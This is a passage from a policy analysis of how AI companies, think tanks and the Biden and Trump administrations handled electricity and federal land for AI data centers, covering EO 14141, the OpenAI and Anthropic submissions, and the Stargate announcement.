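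Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 included some of those remedies. According to Certrec's *White House Unveils AI Plan to Fast-Track Data Centers, Power Projects*, it recommended more categorical exclusions for data centers, federal land for them, and access to FAST-41, a program that coordinates federal permits for large projects. SCSP wrote in *Winning the AI Race* that the administration's approach "aligns closely" with SCSP's recommendations, including some it had sent to the White House science office. That submission is a documented way SCSP could have influenced the plan, but SCSP's claim that the plan matches its recommendations doesn't show that it did.

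Agencies already used exclusions. More than 99.5% of federal highway projects relied on them in fiscal year 2022, according to the Institute for Progress, and the Department of Energy had already widened its own for power lines, batteries and solar panels. CSIS and the Institute for Progress also both wanted the clean-power rule gone, but Trump didn't need a think tank to turn him against it. Schneider already assumed that it would "obviously disappear" under the new president.

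The think tanks' more unusual proposals are a better test of their influence, and these were less successful. The Action Plan didn't adopt the idea of giving data centers priority for turbines. It did include security measures, but the ones MeriTalk describes would keep adversaries' technology out of US infrastructure and require American hardware and software. The Institute for Progress had instead proposed giving companies faster access to power if they protected their models against theft.

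Aschenbrenner's essay had prominent readers, including Ivanka Trump, who endorsed it. But she held no post in her father's second administration, and her endorsement isn't evidence that the essay influenced any particular measure.

### Is power really the limit?

Epoch AI disputed the premise of these plans in *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (December 2025), arguing that power shortages would probably add "months — but not years" to construction.

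US electricity supply barely grew for decades, but Epoch AI attributes this more to weak demand than to an inability to build. If demand had far exceeded what the country could supply, prices should have risen, but after inflation they have hardly changed in 20 years. Developers can also afford to pay more for power, because the chips in a leading data center cost about ten times as much as its electricity. Even if the price of electricity tripled, power would still cost far less than the chips.

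Epoch AI assumes that AI will need 100 GW in the United States by 2030, more than its own forecast of 30 to 80 GW, and looks for ways to supply it. It doesn't estimate how much of the gas equipment would go to US buyers. The estimate in the table assumes that they would get 20% to 40% of the equipment's capacity, matching the share of revenue that the big turbine makers earn from the United States, and counts 80% of that capacity as dependable.

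| Source | Potential by about 2030 | Usable for new US demand |
|---|---|---|
| Gas turbines from GE Vernova and Siemens | Over 200 GW worldwide | About 32–64 GW |
| Solar | 200 GW | 40 GW |
| Data centers cutting their use at peak times | 76 GW | 76 GW |

Gas and solar together total 72 to 104 GW. All new customers would have to share that capacity, and CSIS points out that closing plants must be replaced before new demand can be met. AI companies could outbid other turbine buyers, and smaller manufacturers, batteries and geothermal plants would add some capacity. Still, the comfortable margin in Epoch AI's case comes from the last row of the table.

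The 76 GW comes from a study of how much new demand the existing grid could serve if data centers cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%, through partial reductions over about 85 hours. CSIS finds no spare capacity because it counts what is available at peak demand, while Epoch AI finds plenty because it counts the rest of the year. Data centers can use this spare power only if they cut back when the grid is strained. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how this would work at close to 100 GW, and technology companies fought a PJM proposal that could have made such cuts compulsory.

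The Atlantic Council's *Replace the Inflation Reduction Act with FUEL-AI*, a proposal for new legislation, points out that although energy is a small share of a data center's cost, the center can't run without it. A rich company can pay to get a turbine sooner, but that leaves another buyer without one until factories expand. Ma reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said his company is short of power rather than GPUs.

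Part of the disagreement is over what limits the power supply. Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout* attributes the delay to grid connections. The median wait for a new power plant to join the grid rose from under 20 months in 2005 to 55 months in 2023. In *Compute in America*, a talk from May 2025, Datta said the key barrier was permit delays caused by the risk of lawsuits, not the availability of energy. If they are right, changing connection and permit rules would help more than subsidizing new power plants.

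Companies are already bypassing the grid. xAI has installed more than 500 MW of turbines near its data centers, according to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. The firm estimates that 1 GW of AI computing can earn $10–12 billion a year. At that rate, each month of delay would cost nearly $1 billion in revenue, so companies have reason to lobby hard even if Epoch AI is right that the delays last only months.

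The evidence so far favors Epoch AI's view. Almost three quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in May 2025, and US projects move faster than those in most other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). But Carnegie also warns that constraints from the grid, permit rules and local opposition are tightening. China can add power faster, but Epoch AI notes that China lacks enough good chips to use that power for AI, so a US electricity shortage wouldn't by itself put China ahead.

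## What the AI companies asked Washington for

AI companies asked for many of the same things as the think tanks, and their leaders could make their case to officials in person. Between September 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic sent Washington a series of papers on the electricity they wanted. Both cited competition with China, and OpenAI also promised jobs. Of the two, only Anthropic told officials when it expected AI to match the best human experts.

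### OpenAI: from 5 GW campuses to 100 GW a year

In September 2024, OpenAI's Sam Altman and the heads of Nvidia, the cloud company CoreWeave and the data center developer QTS went to the White House to discuss power for AI, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI pitched White House on multiple 5GW data centers*. OpenAI gave officials its paper *Infrastructure is Destiny* (2024), on the benefits of building 5 GW data center campuses in various states.

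OpenAI wrote that it based the 5 GW figure on trends in the computing power that leading models need, but it didn't show the calculation. A source at the company said the figure was only "illustrative", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. Each campus would hold 2 million GPUs and cost $100 billion, or $20 billion per gigawatt. That estimate now looks far too low. A year later, OpenAI expected to invest over $400 billion in nearly 7 GW of sites for its Stargate data center program, or more than $57 billion per gigawatt.

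Most of the paper is about jobs. OpenAI estimated that running one campus in Texas would create or support 48,279 jobs, including 4,000 at the campus itself. The rest would be at suppliers and at businesses where campus and supplier workers spend their wages. The estimates come from an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry passes to others. Such models usually assume spare workers are available, so they can't show how many people would move from other jobs.

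The paper's other argument is that China wants to lead the world in AI by 2030. Meyer (2024), writing in Fortune, connected the plan to OpenAI's ambition to build AI as intelligent as people, but OpenAI didn't mention AGI in the paper.

OpenAI also warned that investors' money would go to Chinese-backed projects if the United States didn't attract it. It put the sum at $175 billion, which a footnote describes as money in infrastructure funds for energy, telecommunications and utilities in general. *AI in America* (2025), an OpenAI economic blueprint first released on January 13, 2025, described the same $175 billion as "awaiting investment in AI projects". By March, OpenAI was putting the sum at "hundreds of billions of dollars".

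OpenAI (2024) made most of the company's legal requests in November 2024. It proposed "AI Economic Zones", in which states would speed up permits in return for federal incentives, and a law to fund and approve transmission lines on the scale of the 1956 interstate highway act. It also asked for government "backstops", such as promises to buy power from expensive new plants, to reduce the risk to private investors. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said at the time that the US AI industry would need about 50 GW by 2030, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI ‘Blueprint’ Calls on US to ‘Act Big’ on AI*. The January blueprint repeated the main requests but gave no figure in gigawatts.

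In February 2025, the Trump administration asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. OpenAI's answer of March 13, by Lehane (2025), again had no gigawatt figure but went further on the law. It asked for:

- categorical exclusions from NEPA in the economic zones, possibly including a national security waiver
- priority for data centers' orders of gas turbines, transformers and switchgear under Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the Institute for Progress had also proposed
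- tax credits, loans and federal commitments to buy computing

This time OpenAI did mention AGI. Lehane wrote that the US industry "approaches artificial general intelligence" while China's Communist Party is determined to overtake it by 2030. That sentence gives no date for AGI. The infrastructure section relies on competition and economic growth, and its argument doesn't depend on AGI being near.

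In May 2025 OpenAI answered a Department of Energy request about using federal sites. It asked for firm deadlines for agencies, pre-approved project types and long-term federal purchase agreements, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Urges Federal Land Use for AI Infrastructure in DOE Proposal*.

OpenAI made its largest request on October 27, 2025. In a letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025) called for a national target of 100 GW of new generating capacity a year, for all uses. He gave no calculation for the target and supported it only by noting that China added 429 GW in 2024 and the United States 51 GW, a difference he called the "electron gap". Much of China's new capacity was solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum most of the time, so the gap in usable electricity is smaller than the gap in capacity.

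As a rough comparison, OpenAI's target is more than twice the annual need implied by the Department of Energy's 2025 assumptions. Under those assumptions, replacing 104 GW of closing plants, supplying 50 GW of new data centers and meeting 51 GW of other growth would take 205 GW by 2030, or about 41 GW a year over five years. The target could still be reasonable if much of the new capacity were solar and wind, because planners count on only a fraction of that capacity at peak times.

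In OpenAI's October letter, Lehane asked the science office to work with Congress to extend a tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, servers and grid equipment. He also asked for a strategic reserve of copper, aluminum and other materials, easier permitting under the Clean Air and Clean Water Acts, and faster grid connections for data centers that agree to use less electricity when supply is short. His main reasons were competition with China and economic growth. OpenAI's analysis found that the first $1 trillion invested in AI infrastructure could add more than 5% to GDP over three years. The letter refers to AGI only in its statement of the company's mission.

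### Anthropic: 50 GW and a forecast of powerful AI

Of these papers, Anthropic's March 6, 2025 response on the Action Plan comes closest to reasoning from an AGI timeline. Anthropic (2025) expected that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and wrote that someone would build it during Trump's term. It defined powerful AI as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, can use a computer as a person does, works alone on tasks for days or weeks, and can control laboratory and factory equipment. In its online summary, Anthropic was more definite, writing that such systems "will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

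The company asked for a national target of 50 GW of additional power for AI by 2027. It projected that training one leading model would take about 5 GW by then, and reasoned that several developers would each need that much, plus power for inference. It didn't show how this added up to 50 GW. To reach the target, it asked for faster permits and transmission approvals, the use of existing federal funds for energy projects, and federal property where power plants and data centers could be built side by side.

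Anthropic's power target and its forecast of powerful AI are both for 2027, but it didn't derive one from the other. Anthropic based the target on the expected size of training runs. It said the need was urgent because developers might otherwise move abroad, where hostile governments could steal or seize their models. Its forecast makes that danger more serious, since these would be the most capable models yet, but a company with no view on AGI could have made the same request.

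Anthropic's *Build AI in America* (2025), published four months later in July, said the US AI sector would need at least 50 GW by 2028, a year later than the earlier target. The company now expected a single training run to use 2 GW in 2027 and 5 GW in 2028.

This time Anthropic supported the 50 GW figure in two ways. First, it cited outside forecasts for 2028. SemiAnalysis forecast 56 GW for AI computing equipment in the United States, Berkeley Lab forecast 74 to 132 GW for all US data centers, and RAND forecast 117 GW for AI worldwide. The United States uses almost half of the world's data center power, and half of RAND's figure is about 58 GW. Second, Anthropic estimated the power needed for training and inference. Four or five developers using 5 GW each for training need 20 to 25 GW, and many experts expect inference to take at least as much again, which gives a total of 40 to 50 GW.

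Berkeley Lab's later work supports the total for 2028 fairly well. Its 2026 central estimate of 464 TWh a year equals an average draw of 53 GW, which needs about 106 GW of connections. Roughly half of that would be for AI. But EPRI and Epoch AI don't expect AI to pass 50 GW in the United States until around 2030.

In *Build AI in America*, Anthropic also suggested that the government choose sites by December 2025 and finish environmental reviews by June 2026. A large data center takes up to two years to build, so one that opens in 2028 needs its permits by 2026. Anthropic wrote that new reactors would come too late to help, and that solar, batteries and geothermal power might be the cheapest sources available in time.

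Anthropic's central proposal was that the federal government lease Defense and Energy Department land for data centers, near other federal land suitable for power plants. Building there avoids state and local zoning but requires federal review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Anthropic thought this was a good tradeoff because the federal government can speed up its own reviews but can do little about a county's. Under the proposal, agencies could study the general effects of AI data centers before choosing any site, then reuse the study for each site.

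For transmission, Anthropic pointed to section 1222 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, which lets the Department of Energy build lines with private developers in parts of the country. According to the department, state regulators can't block such a line because Congress didn't give them authority over the department. If utilities still couldn't connect AI projects within two to three years, the president might order them to under the Defense Production Act. Alternatively, the Secretary of Energy might issue an emergency order under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, on the ground that a sudden rise in electricity demand is an emergency, but would have to renew it every 90 days. Anthropic called these powers a last resort and acknowledged that using them could be politically difficult.

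In the paper, Anthropic argued for speed by citing national security, the economy and China, which it said could issue construction permits in three to six months. Anthropic chose 2028 because of the power that training would need, and didn't repeat the March forecast to justify the date.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

The older technology companies asked for less dramatic changes. In March 2025 Google called on federal and local governments to work together on policy reforms to meet "surging energy needs". In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google also welcomed Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, as OpenAI and Anthropic did.

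In written testimony to a Senate committee in May 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said 50-year-old infrastructure couldn't meet demand from AI, factories returning to the US, and electrification, as quoted in Reuters' *Microsoft to urge senators to speed permitting for AI* (2025). He told senators that his main concern was how long the Army Corps of Engineers takes to issue wetlands permits, according to S&P Global's *AI sector frets that environmental permitting hinders power generation growth* (2025), a complaint any large builder might make regardless of its views on AGI.

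PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* described Meta's recommendations as centered on Llama, its family of openly available models. Meta's energy plans are clearer from its contracts. In January 2026 Meta (2026) announced agreements with Vistra, TerraPower, Oklo and Constellation to support up to 6.6 GW of new and existing nuclear power by 2035. As with CSIS's nuclear hubs, any reactor that opens in the 2030s would be too late if AGI arrives in 2028.

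### What the government adopted

The Trump administration shared much of the companies' agenda. In its July 2025 Action Plan, it recommended changes to environmental reviews and permits so that developers could build data centers quickly (Morgan Lewis, *‘America’s AI Action Plan’ Encourages Reforms for Rapid Data Center Buildout*, 2025). The companies' more specific requests had mixed results.

| Request | Company | What the government did |
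|---|---|---|
| Federal land for data centers | Anthropic, March 2025; OpenAI, May 2025 | Biden had already ordered it in January 2025; the Action Plan also recommended it |
| More NEPA categorical exclusions | OpenAI, March 2025; Anthropic, July 2025 | The Action Plan recommended them |
| Standard federal rules for connecting large loads | OpenAI, October 2025 | Energy Secretary Wright had asked FERC for a rule four days earlier; in June 2026 FERC told grid operators to justify or change their own rules |
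| Priority for data centers' turbine orders | OpenAI, March 2025 | Not in the Action Plan |
| Emergency orders to connect AI projects, as a last resort | Anthropic, July 2025 | The Department of Energy used emergency orders for other purposes, such as keeping old plants open |
| A national target: 50 GW for AI by 2027, or 100 GW a year for all uses | Anthropic, March 2025; OpenAI, October 2025 | No such target among the main federal measures |

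Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's March submission. But NITRD, the federal office that helped collect the submissions, published 10,068 of them. Infrastructure investment was a theme many organizations shared, according to American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. When many people ask for faster permits and the government speeds them up, the match doesn't show whose request mattered or whether officials needed persuading.

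Some of the companies' requests came too late to have prompted the policies they supported. Anthropic and OpenAI asked the Trump administration for federal land after Biden had offered it, and Lehane's October letter thanked the Department of Energy for a proposal it had already made to FERC. The companies and think tanks also borrowed from one another. *Build AI in America* cites Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress to support its 5 GW forecast, so an official who proposed a 5 GW site could have taken the number from either source.

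The Action Plan could have copied directly from OpenAI's submission without crediting it, because the submission includes a notice that the government may reuse its contents in the plan "without attribution".

There is better evidence for the September 2024 meeting. In its January 2025 report on AI and power, the White House wrote that it created its Task Force on AI Datacenter Infrastructure "following" the meeting with the companies, and that the task force then worked with several of them on critical projects. This shows that the companies had access and that officials acted soon afterwards, but not that the task force was the companies' idea. It also doesn't link the task force to AGI, since OpenAI based its case on jobs and China in its paper for that meeting.

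### Do the companies exaggerate the urgency?

Every company here would profit from the measures it asked for, because faster permits bring revenue sooner and federal guarantees make borrowing cheaper. OpenAI had a particular need for outside money. Data Center Dynamics reported that investors valued the company at $157 billion in late 2024 and that it was thought to be losing money. One $100 billion campus would have cost nearly two thirds of that valuation. In his March submission, Lehane acknowledged that data centers take a great deal of capital, "particularly for newcomers" competing with the established cloud companies. Smith, by contrast, complained mainly about permits. Finances may explain this difference better than beliefs about AGI do.

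A company that needs this kind of help has a reason to present delay as a national emergency, as Anthropic and OpenAI both did. Warnings about China help make that case, whether or not the warnings are true.

The companies can reply that they are investing heavily on the same expectations they describe to officials. Meta has signed contracts for nuclear power and OpenAI has committed to Stargate, which would be very strange if their executives privately thought demand for AI would soon level off. Todd's comparison also found that the companies' forecasts of AI progress have held up fairly well.

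But this spending is better evidence that the companies expect demand for AI than that they expect AGI by a certain date. OpenAI had more than 800 million weekly users by October 2025 and could want many more data centers just to serve them. Even if the companies' beliefs are sincere, that doesn't justify public guarantees. OpenAI estimated in 2024 that a 5 GW campus would bring in $40 billion a year against $28 billion in costs. Investors who believe that estimate should be willing to pay for most of the campus themselves, and if they don't believe it, a federal guarantee moves the risk to taxpayers.

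The objection is weaker against permit reform, which can be worthwhile even if its supporters profit from it. But the objection is a good reason to check the companies' figures against independent ones. Anthropic's figure of 50 GW for 2028 is reasonably close to independent estimates, but the 2027 date the company gave in March looks too early.

### Positions in late 2026

Anthropic has since stopped attaching a year to the 50 GW. Its *Covering electricity price increases* says the US AI sector will need at least that much "over the next several years". The company also promised to cover any increases in consumers' electricity prices that its data centers cause. A later Google white paper called for an "Eisenhower Highway Program" for the grid and broad federal permit reform, according to New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure*. Google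 accepted that large data centers should add energy capacity and pay for the infrastructure they need. Rising power bills had made the cost to other customers a political problem, and in March 2026 Trump asked the companies to make much the same commitments in a voluntary pledge.

Training runs seem to be well behind Anthropic's March 2025 projection of 5 GW by 2027. The GPUs that trained GPT-6 Astra probably drew only a few hundred megawatts. Other developers may have done larger runs, but reaching 5 GW in a year would take a huge jump. Anthropic's forecast of AI capabilities has held up better than its forecast of the power needed. If OpenAI's Greg Brockman is right that his company has already reached AGI, it did so with far less than 5 GW.

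On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had chosen to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making sure a model behaves as its developers intend). In 2025 the company had warned that a lack of power might force US developers to postpone important research. The delay is compatible with that warning because Anthropic had also asked the government in March 2025 to help protect AI models from theft, and six weeks is short compared with the years a grid connection can take.

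## The January 2025 order on AI data centers on federal land

President Biden signed Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office. It required the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal sites for AI data centers, invite proposals and lease the land to companies. The companies would build and own the data centers at their own expense, and would have to secure enough new clean power to run them. Trump revoked the order on July 23, 2025, before either department had invited any proposals.

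### From a White House meeting to an order

The order grew out of the September 12, 2024, meeting at which OpenAI argued for 5 GW campuses. According to the White House (2024), Dario Amodei of Anthropic also attended, as did executives from Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and the power companies AES and Exelon. The officials included Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated policy on technology and national security, and Benjamin Della Rocca, who later led the drafting of the order.

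The task force that Biden's staff set up after the meeting began with modest steps under existing law. Each agency would name one contact for developers, the Army Corps of Engineers would list existing wetlands permits that data centers could use, and the Department of Energy would share information about closed coal plants. Everyone on the published list of meeting participants came from industry or government. Three weeks after the meeting, public-interest groups wrote to Biden to express concern about it (National Consumer Law Center, 2024).

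On October 24, 2024, Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). He put his chief of staff's office in charge of streamlining permits for "AI-enabling infrastructure", including power plants and transmission lines. He also asked for a study of US competitiveness in AI, and officials published its findings on power and permits the same day as the January order. The memorandum set no target for the number or size of data centers and no deadline for building them. The January order added deadlines and a way to choose sites.

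### The calendar

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | Defense and Energy each identify at least three sites, if possible |
| March 15, 2025 | The Department of the Interior identifies public land for clean power plants to serve those sites |
| March 31, 2025 | Defense and Energy invite proposals, due within 30 days |
| June 30, 2025 | The two departments announce winners and settle how they can apply for leases |
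| End of 2025 | Agencies issue all construction permits, or do so as soon as the law allows |
| January 1, 2026 | Target for developers to start building |
| December 31, 2027 | Target for running at full capacity |

Before offering a site, a department had to confirm that it had the legal authority to lease it. The Department of Energy already had some experience with this. It had recently chosen developers for solar projects on land once used for the nuclear weapons program, according to *Trump Administration Makes Move To Build AI Infrastructure on Federal Lands*, by the law firm Perkins Coie.

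Winning the competition would only have allowed a company to apply for a lease and permits. *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites*, a client guide from the law firm Gibson Dunn, describes the practical aim as six fully permitted data centers by the end of 2025, three for each department.

### What developers would have to accept

The most demanding lease term required developers to secure new clean generation that could deliver power to the data center through the grid and match its electricity use hour by hour.

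A data center drawing a steady 1 GW uses 24 gigawatt-hours a day. A large solar farm could produce that much during the day but would supply nothing at night. If solar covers ten hours of demand, the developer needs another 14 gigawatt-hours from batteries or from sources that run at night, such as geothermal or nuclear plants. Gas counted as clean only if the plant captured at least 90% of its carbon dioxide and stored it permanently.

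The other main terms, as printed in the Federal Register, were these:

- Developers pay all costs, including market rent, new transmission, the agencies' environmental reviews and the eventual removal of the facilities.
- They follow federal security standards for buildings, equipment and model weights. They also report their investors, and the Secretaries can limit the role of any they consider a security risk.
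- They sign an agreement with the AI Safety Institute, then the Commerce Department's AI testing body, to cooperate on research and on evaluating their models for national security risks.
- They offer the government access to their models for national security work, on terms at least as good as market rates.
- They buy an "appropriate share" of their advanced chips from US factories, or prepare a plan to start using US-made chips.
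- They plan how to offer startups and small firms any computing power that they don't need for training leading models.

In NSM-25, Biden had made testing by the AI Safety Institute voluntary. Under the order, a company that wanted federal land would have to agree to cooperate with testing, but the institute still couldn't stop it from releasing a model. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the two departments would have set the share of US-made chips separately for each project.

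In its fact sheet, the White House listed union-friendly practices and prevailing wages among the lease obligations. But the order itself makes them one of 16 factors for choosing lease winners, alongside financing, energy efficiency and construction experience.

The Secretaries also had considerable discretion over the lease terms. They had to impose them only as far as the law allowed and was consistent with national defense, national security or the public interest. A later Secretary who thought a condition was slowing an important project could have argued for relaxing it without a new order.

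### The order's wording on future AI

The order does not contain the terms "artificial general intelligence" or "superintelligence," but a few passages might suggest that officials expected something like AGI soon.

Biden wanted infrastructure built "on the time frame needed to ensure United States leadership over competitors" who were already racing. He based the urgency on this race and did not specify a date or level of AI ability. He also warned that adversaries might get hold of "powerful future systems", which assumes AI will keep improving, but not that it will match people at most intellectual work.

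The order also calls for more work on risks from "the powerful capabilities that future frontier AI may possess". It defines a frontier AI data center as one that can develop a model roughly as good as the best at the time, or better. This would cover a site that trains AGI, but also one that trains a slightly better chatbot if no stronger model existed.

Biden was just as cautious in NSM-25. He noted that nobody can predict technological change with certainty, then wrote that AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose". His economic adviser was no more specific about timing. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum*, Brainard (2024) promised support for rapid growth in AI infrastructure "over the next several years".

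When Chhabra briefed reporters on the order, he said leading developers would want data centers of up to 5 GW for training by around 2028, Insurance Journal reported. This came closest to a dated forecast of AGI, but it predicted how much power companies would want, not what their models would be able to do. It probably explains the order's timetable better than any date for AGI does, since a site running at full capacity at the end of 2027 would be ready for the training runs of 2028. Chhabra's security argument didn't depend on AGI either. He said existing systems already showed remarkable military potential and posed significant risks in cyberattacks and the design of biological and other weapons.

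The economic forecasts that officials published that day were modest. The White House's *AI Assessment* (2025) cites estimates that AI will add between 0.07% and 1.5% a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Someone who expected AI to do most intellectual work by 2028 would presumably have expected a larger effect, but the White House economists may not have agreed with the national security staff.

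Other parts of the order fit AGI expectations better. Applicants had to describe the training they planned to do, protect the resulting weights and let the government help evaluate the models. Officials would not have needed these requirements if they had wanted only construction jobs or more cloud computing. They evidently thought the next few generations of models could matter a great deal for national security. That view is consistent with believing AGI was near, but also with worrying about better cyberweapons. The order also called for a list of up to ten sites where new reactors could serve AI data centers by the end of 2035, so officials were planning for demand long after 2028 as well.

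### Was the calendar feasible?

The order's schedule looks very tight by the White House's own figures. By its account, a full environmental impact statement took about four years on average, a wetlands permit one and a half to two years, and a new transmission line four years. A 2023 law had capped impact statements at two years and environmental assessments, a shorter kind of review, at one. Developers could go through several of these processes at once, but the order left only six months between choosing the winning developers and issuing their permits.

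Officials hoped to avoid the slowest steps by choosing the right land. The departments were to favor sites away from wetlands and close to high-voltage lines with spare capacity. They were also to look for planned power plants nearby that had a grid connection agreement but no buyer. Meanwhile, the Defense Department would write a general environmental study that could be reused at each site, and finish it at about the time the proposals came in. Anthropic also proposed a reusable study of this kind six months after the order.

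A later competition suggests that the first half of Biden's schedule was realistic. In October 2025 the Air Force offered companies about 3,100 acres on five bases. It gave them until November 14 to submit proposals and planned to choose in January, according to Air Force Times' *US Air Force to lease base land for private AI data centers* (2025). That is about as fast as Biden's schedule from March 31 to June 30. But the Air Force left environmental assessments and detailed design until after the selection, and didn't promise to finish them in six months.

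Anthropic estimated that two years was enough to build a data center, but supplying the power was harder. Reactors and probably new transmission lines would have taken too long, which left mainly solar, wind and batteries, ideally from projects already under way. One or two well-placed sites might have opened a first phase by the end of 2027, but it was unrealistic to expect six sites of around a gigawatt each to be running at full capacity with matching clean power by then. The order allowed for delay by calling the construction and operating dates "targets" and letting permits come later if the law required it.

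### Did the conditions defeat the purpose?

NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, objected on the day of the signing. In *Good Intentions, Bad Execution*, NetChoice policy director Patrick Hedger welcomed the access to federal land and the faster permits. But he argued that the rules on labor, materials and energy would "only delay these projects", and compared the order to Biden's slow programs for car chargers and broadband. Fist and Datta of the Institute for Progress also objected to the energy rule, because it ruled out ordinary gas plants.

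When Trump revoked the order, the White House gave a similar reason, writing in *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) that the order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". The order did include climate requirements, but it had no explicit requirement on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and the word "diversity" appears only in a passage about geology. The closest provisions deal with labor standards, consultation with tribes and air pollution near the sites.

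Others thought the order moved too fast. Just Security's *Unpacking the Biden Administration's Executive Order on AI Infrastructure* argued that the end-of-2025 target for permits put winning the AI race ahead of careful environmental scrutiny. It also warned that the long list of conditions could put off investors and favor large companies with the staff to comply. That second point is persuasive, because applicants would have had only 30 days to address all 16 selection factors in their proposals. Biden had tried to protect smaller firms by offering them technical help and telling the departments to pick at least one qualified group of small or medium-sized organizations. The Atlantic Council thought collective ownership by such groups could make the AI industry more competitive.

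The Biden White House defended the power requirement mainly on cost grounds. If a 1 GW data center joins a regional grid without a new plant, demand rises but supply doesn't, which may make everyone's electricity more expensive. This is a good argument for making developers bring new power, but a new gas plant would protect other customers just as well. The case for *clean* power rested on Biden's goal of a pollution-free power sector by 2035 and his wish for the United States to lead in clean technology, so people who didn't share those goals had little reason to accept the delay.

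Officials could also point out that the largest cloud companies had reaffirmed their net-zero and clean-energy commitments at the September 2024 meeting. But the rule required more than the companies had offered, because hourly matching is stricter than a general promise to reach net zero. Using gas wouldn't have guaranteed faster power either, since developers had to wait for turbines.

The critics were probably right that the clean-power rule would have delayed gigawatt-scale projects. Their case against the labor standards is weaker, since the standards were one factor among many and NetChoice didn't estimate how much delay they would cause. Neither claim was tested in practice, because no company signed a lease under the order.

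### Six months in force

Trump left the order in place when he took office, and the Department of Energy continued with a version of the plan. On April 7 it published its *Request for Information on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure on DOE Lands* (2025), which lists 16 possible sites, compared with the three Biden had asked for. The department wanted construction to start by the end of 2025 and operation by the end of 2027, almost exactly Biden's dates. It also said that developers might have to pay all the costs.

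The department cited an AI order Trump had signed in January to justify the request, without mentioning Biden's order. The department's contact for the request was Neelesh Nerurkar, who had attended the September 2024 meeting as a White House energy adviser. Perkins Coie found the request "largely consistent" with Biden's order, except that the department now asked developers which energy sources they preferred instead of requiring clean ones.

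The department was still only asking for information a week after it should have been inviting proposals. It had yet to announce its first site in late May, according to ExchangeMonitor's *First DOE data center announcement sought within 90 days* (2025). It had dropped the clean-power rule by then, so the rule can't explain why choosing a site took so long. The department named four sites on July 24, the day after Biden's order was revoked, according to *DOE picks 4 sites to build data centers on federal land* (Marshall, 2025). It must have done much of the work of choosing them while the order was still in force.

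The Defense Department made less progress. The Air Force had been studying possible locations since early 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Bases to Host AI Data Centers on Unused Land*. The magazine credits a January order from Trump, but the January order that told the department to find sites was Biden's. The phrase it quotes, "suitable sites on military installations", comes from the Trump order that replaced Biden's, the White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025). Trump's order kept the leasing of federal land but not Biden's terms on clean power and model evaluations. Breaking Defense called the Air Force's October offer the department's first concrete step under Trump's order. The offer came more than six months after Biden's deadline for inviting proposals.

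## The Stargate announcement and the government's part in it

On January 21, 2025, a week after Biden signed his order, President Trump hosted three executives at the White House to announce Stargate, a new company that would spend $500 billion on AI data centers in the United States. The executives were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Masayoshi Son of the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Larry Ellison of Oracle, which sells software and cloud computing. The companies and their investors were to provide the money. Trump promised to help them get electricity, but he announced no grant, contract or order for Stargate.

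### What the partners announced

Son told Trump that the partners would start deploying $100 billion immediately and aimed to reach $500 billion in four years, "within your term", according to the transcript *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025). Trump said the project would create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately".

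OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a joint statement with SoftBank, set out each company's role. SoftBank would be responsible for the project's finances and OpenAI for its operations, and Son would be its chairman. Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investment fund, would also put in equity. Oracle, OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia would build and run the computing system. Microsoft and the chip firm Arm were also technology partners.

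The two companies described the data centers as infrastructure "for OpenAI". Sources told the Financial Times that OpenAI would be the only user and that the project would get no government funding, according to SiliconANGLE's *New details emerge about Project Stargate as Meta discloses $60B+ AI investment* (2025). Stargate was therefore one company's plan to get more computing power, though some news reports treated it as a government program for the whole US AI industry.

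### The reasons they gave

| | AGI | Jobs and growth | Medicine | China and US leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | Not mentioned | Over 100,000 jobs | Asked Altman about it | Wanted to keep the technology in the US; called China a competitor |
| Son | "coming very, very soon", with superintelligence to follow | A "golden age" for America | Only a general promise to solve hard problems | Not mentioned |
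| Ellison | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Better use of health records, cancer blood tests, personal cancer vaccines | Not mentioned |
| Altman | Wanted it "to get built here" | Hundreds of thousands of jobs and a new industry | Faster cures, in answer to Trump | Glad to build in the US; didn't mention China |
| OpenAI and SoftBank's statement | Called Stargate "critical on the path" to AGI that benefits humanity | Hundreds of thousands of jobs; reindustrialization | Not mentioned | US leadership and national security; didn't name China |

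Son and Altman told the president directly that AGI was part of Stargate's purpose. Neither gave a date for AGI or said that it required the data centers to be ready by a certain year. The four years in Son's plan match Trump's term. Altman expected AGI within that term, but at the White House he talked about where it would be built.

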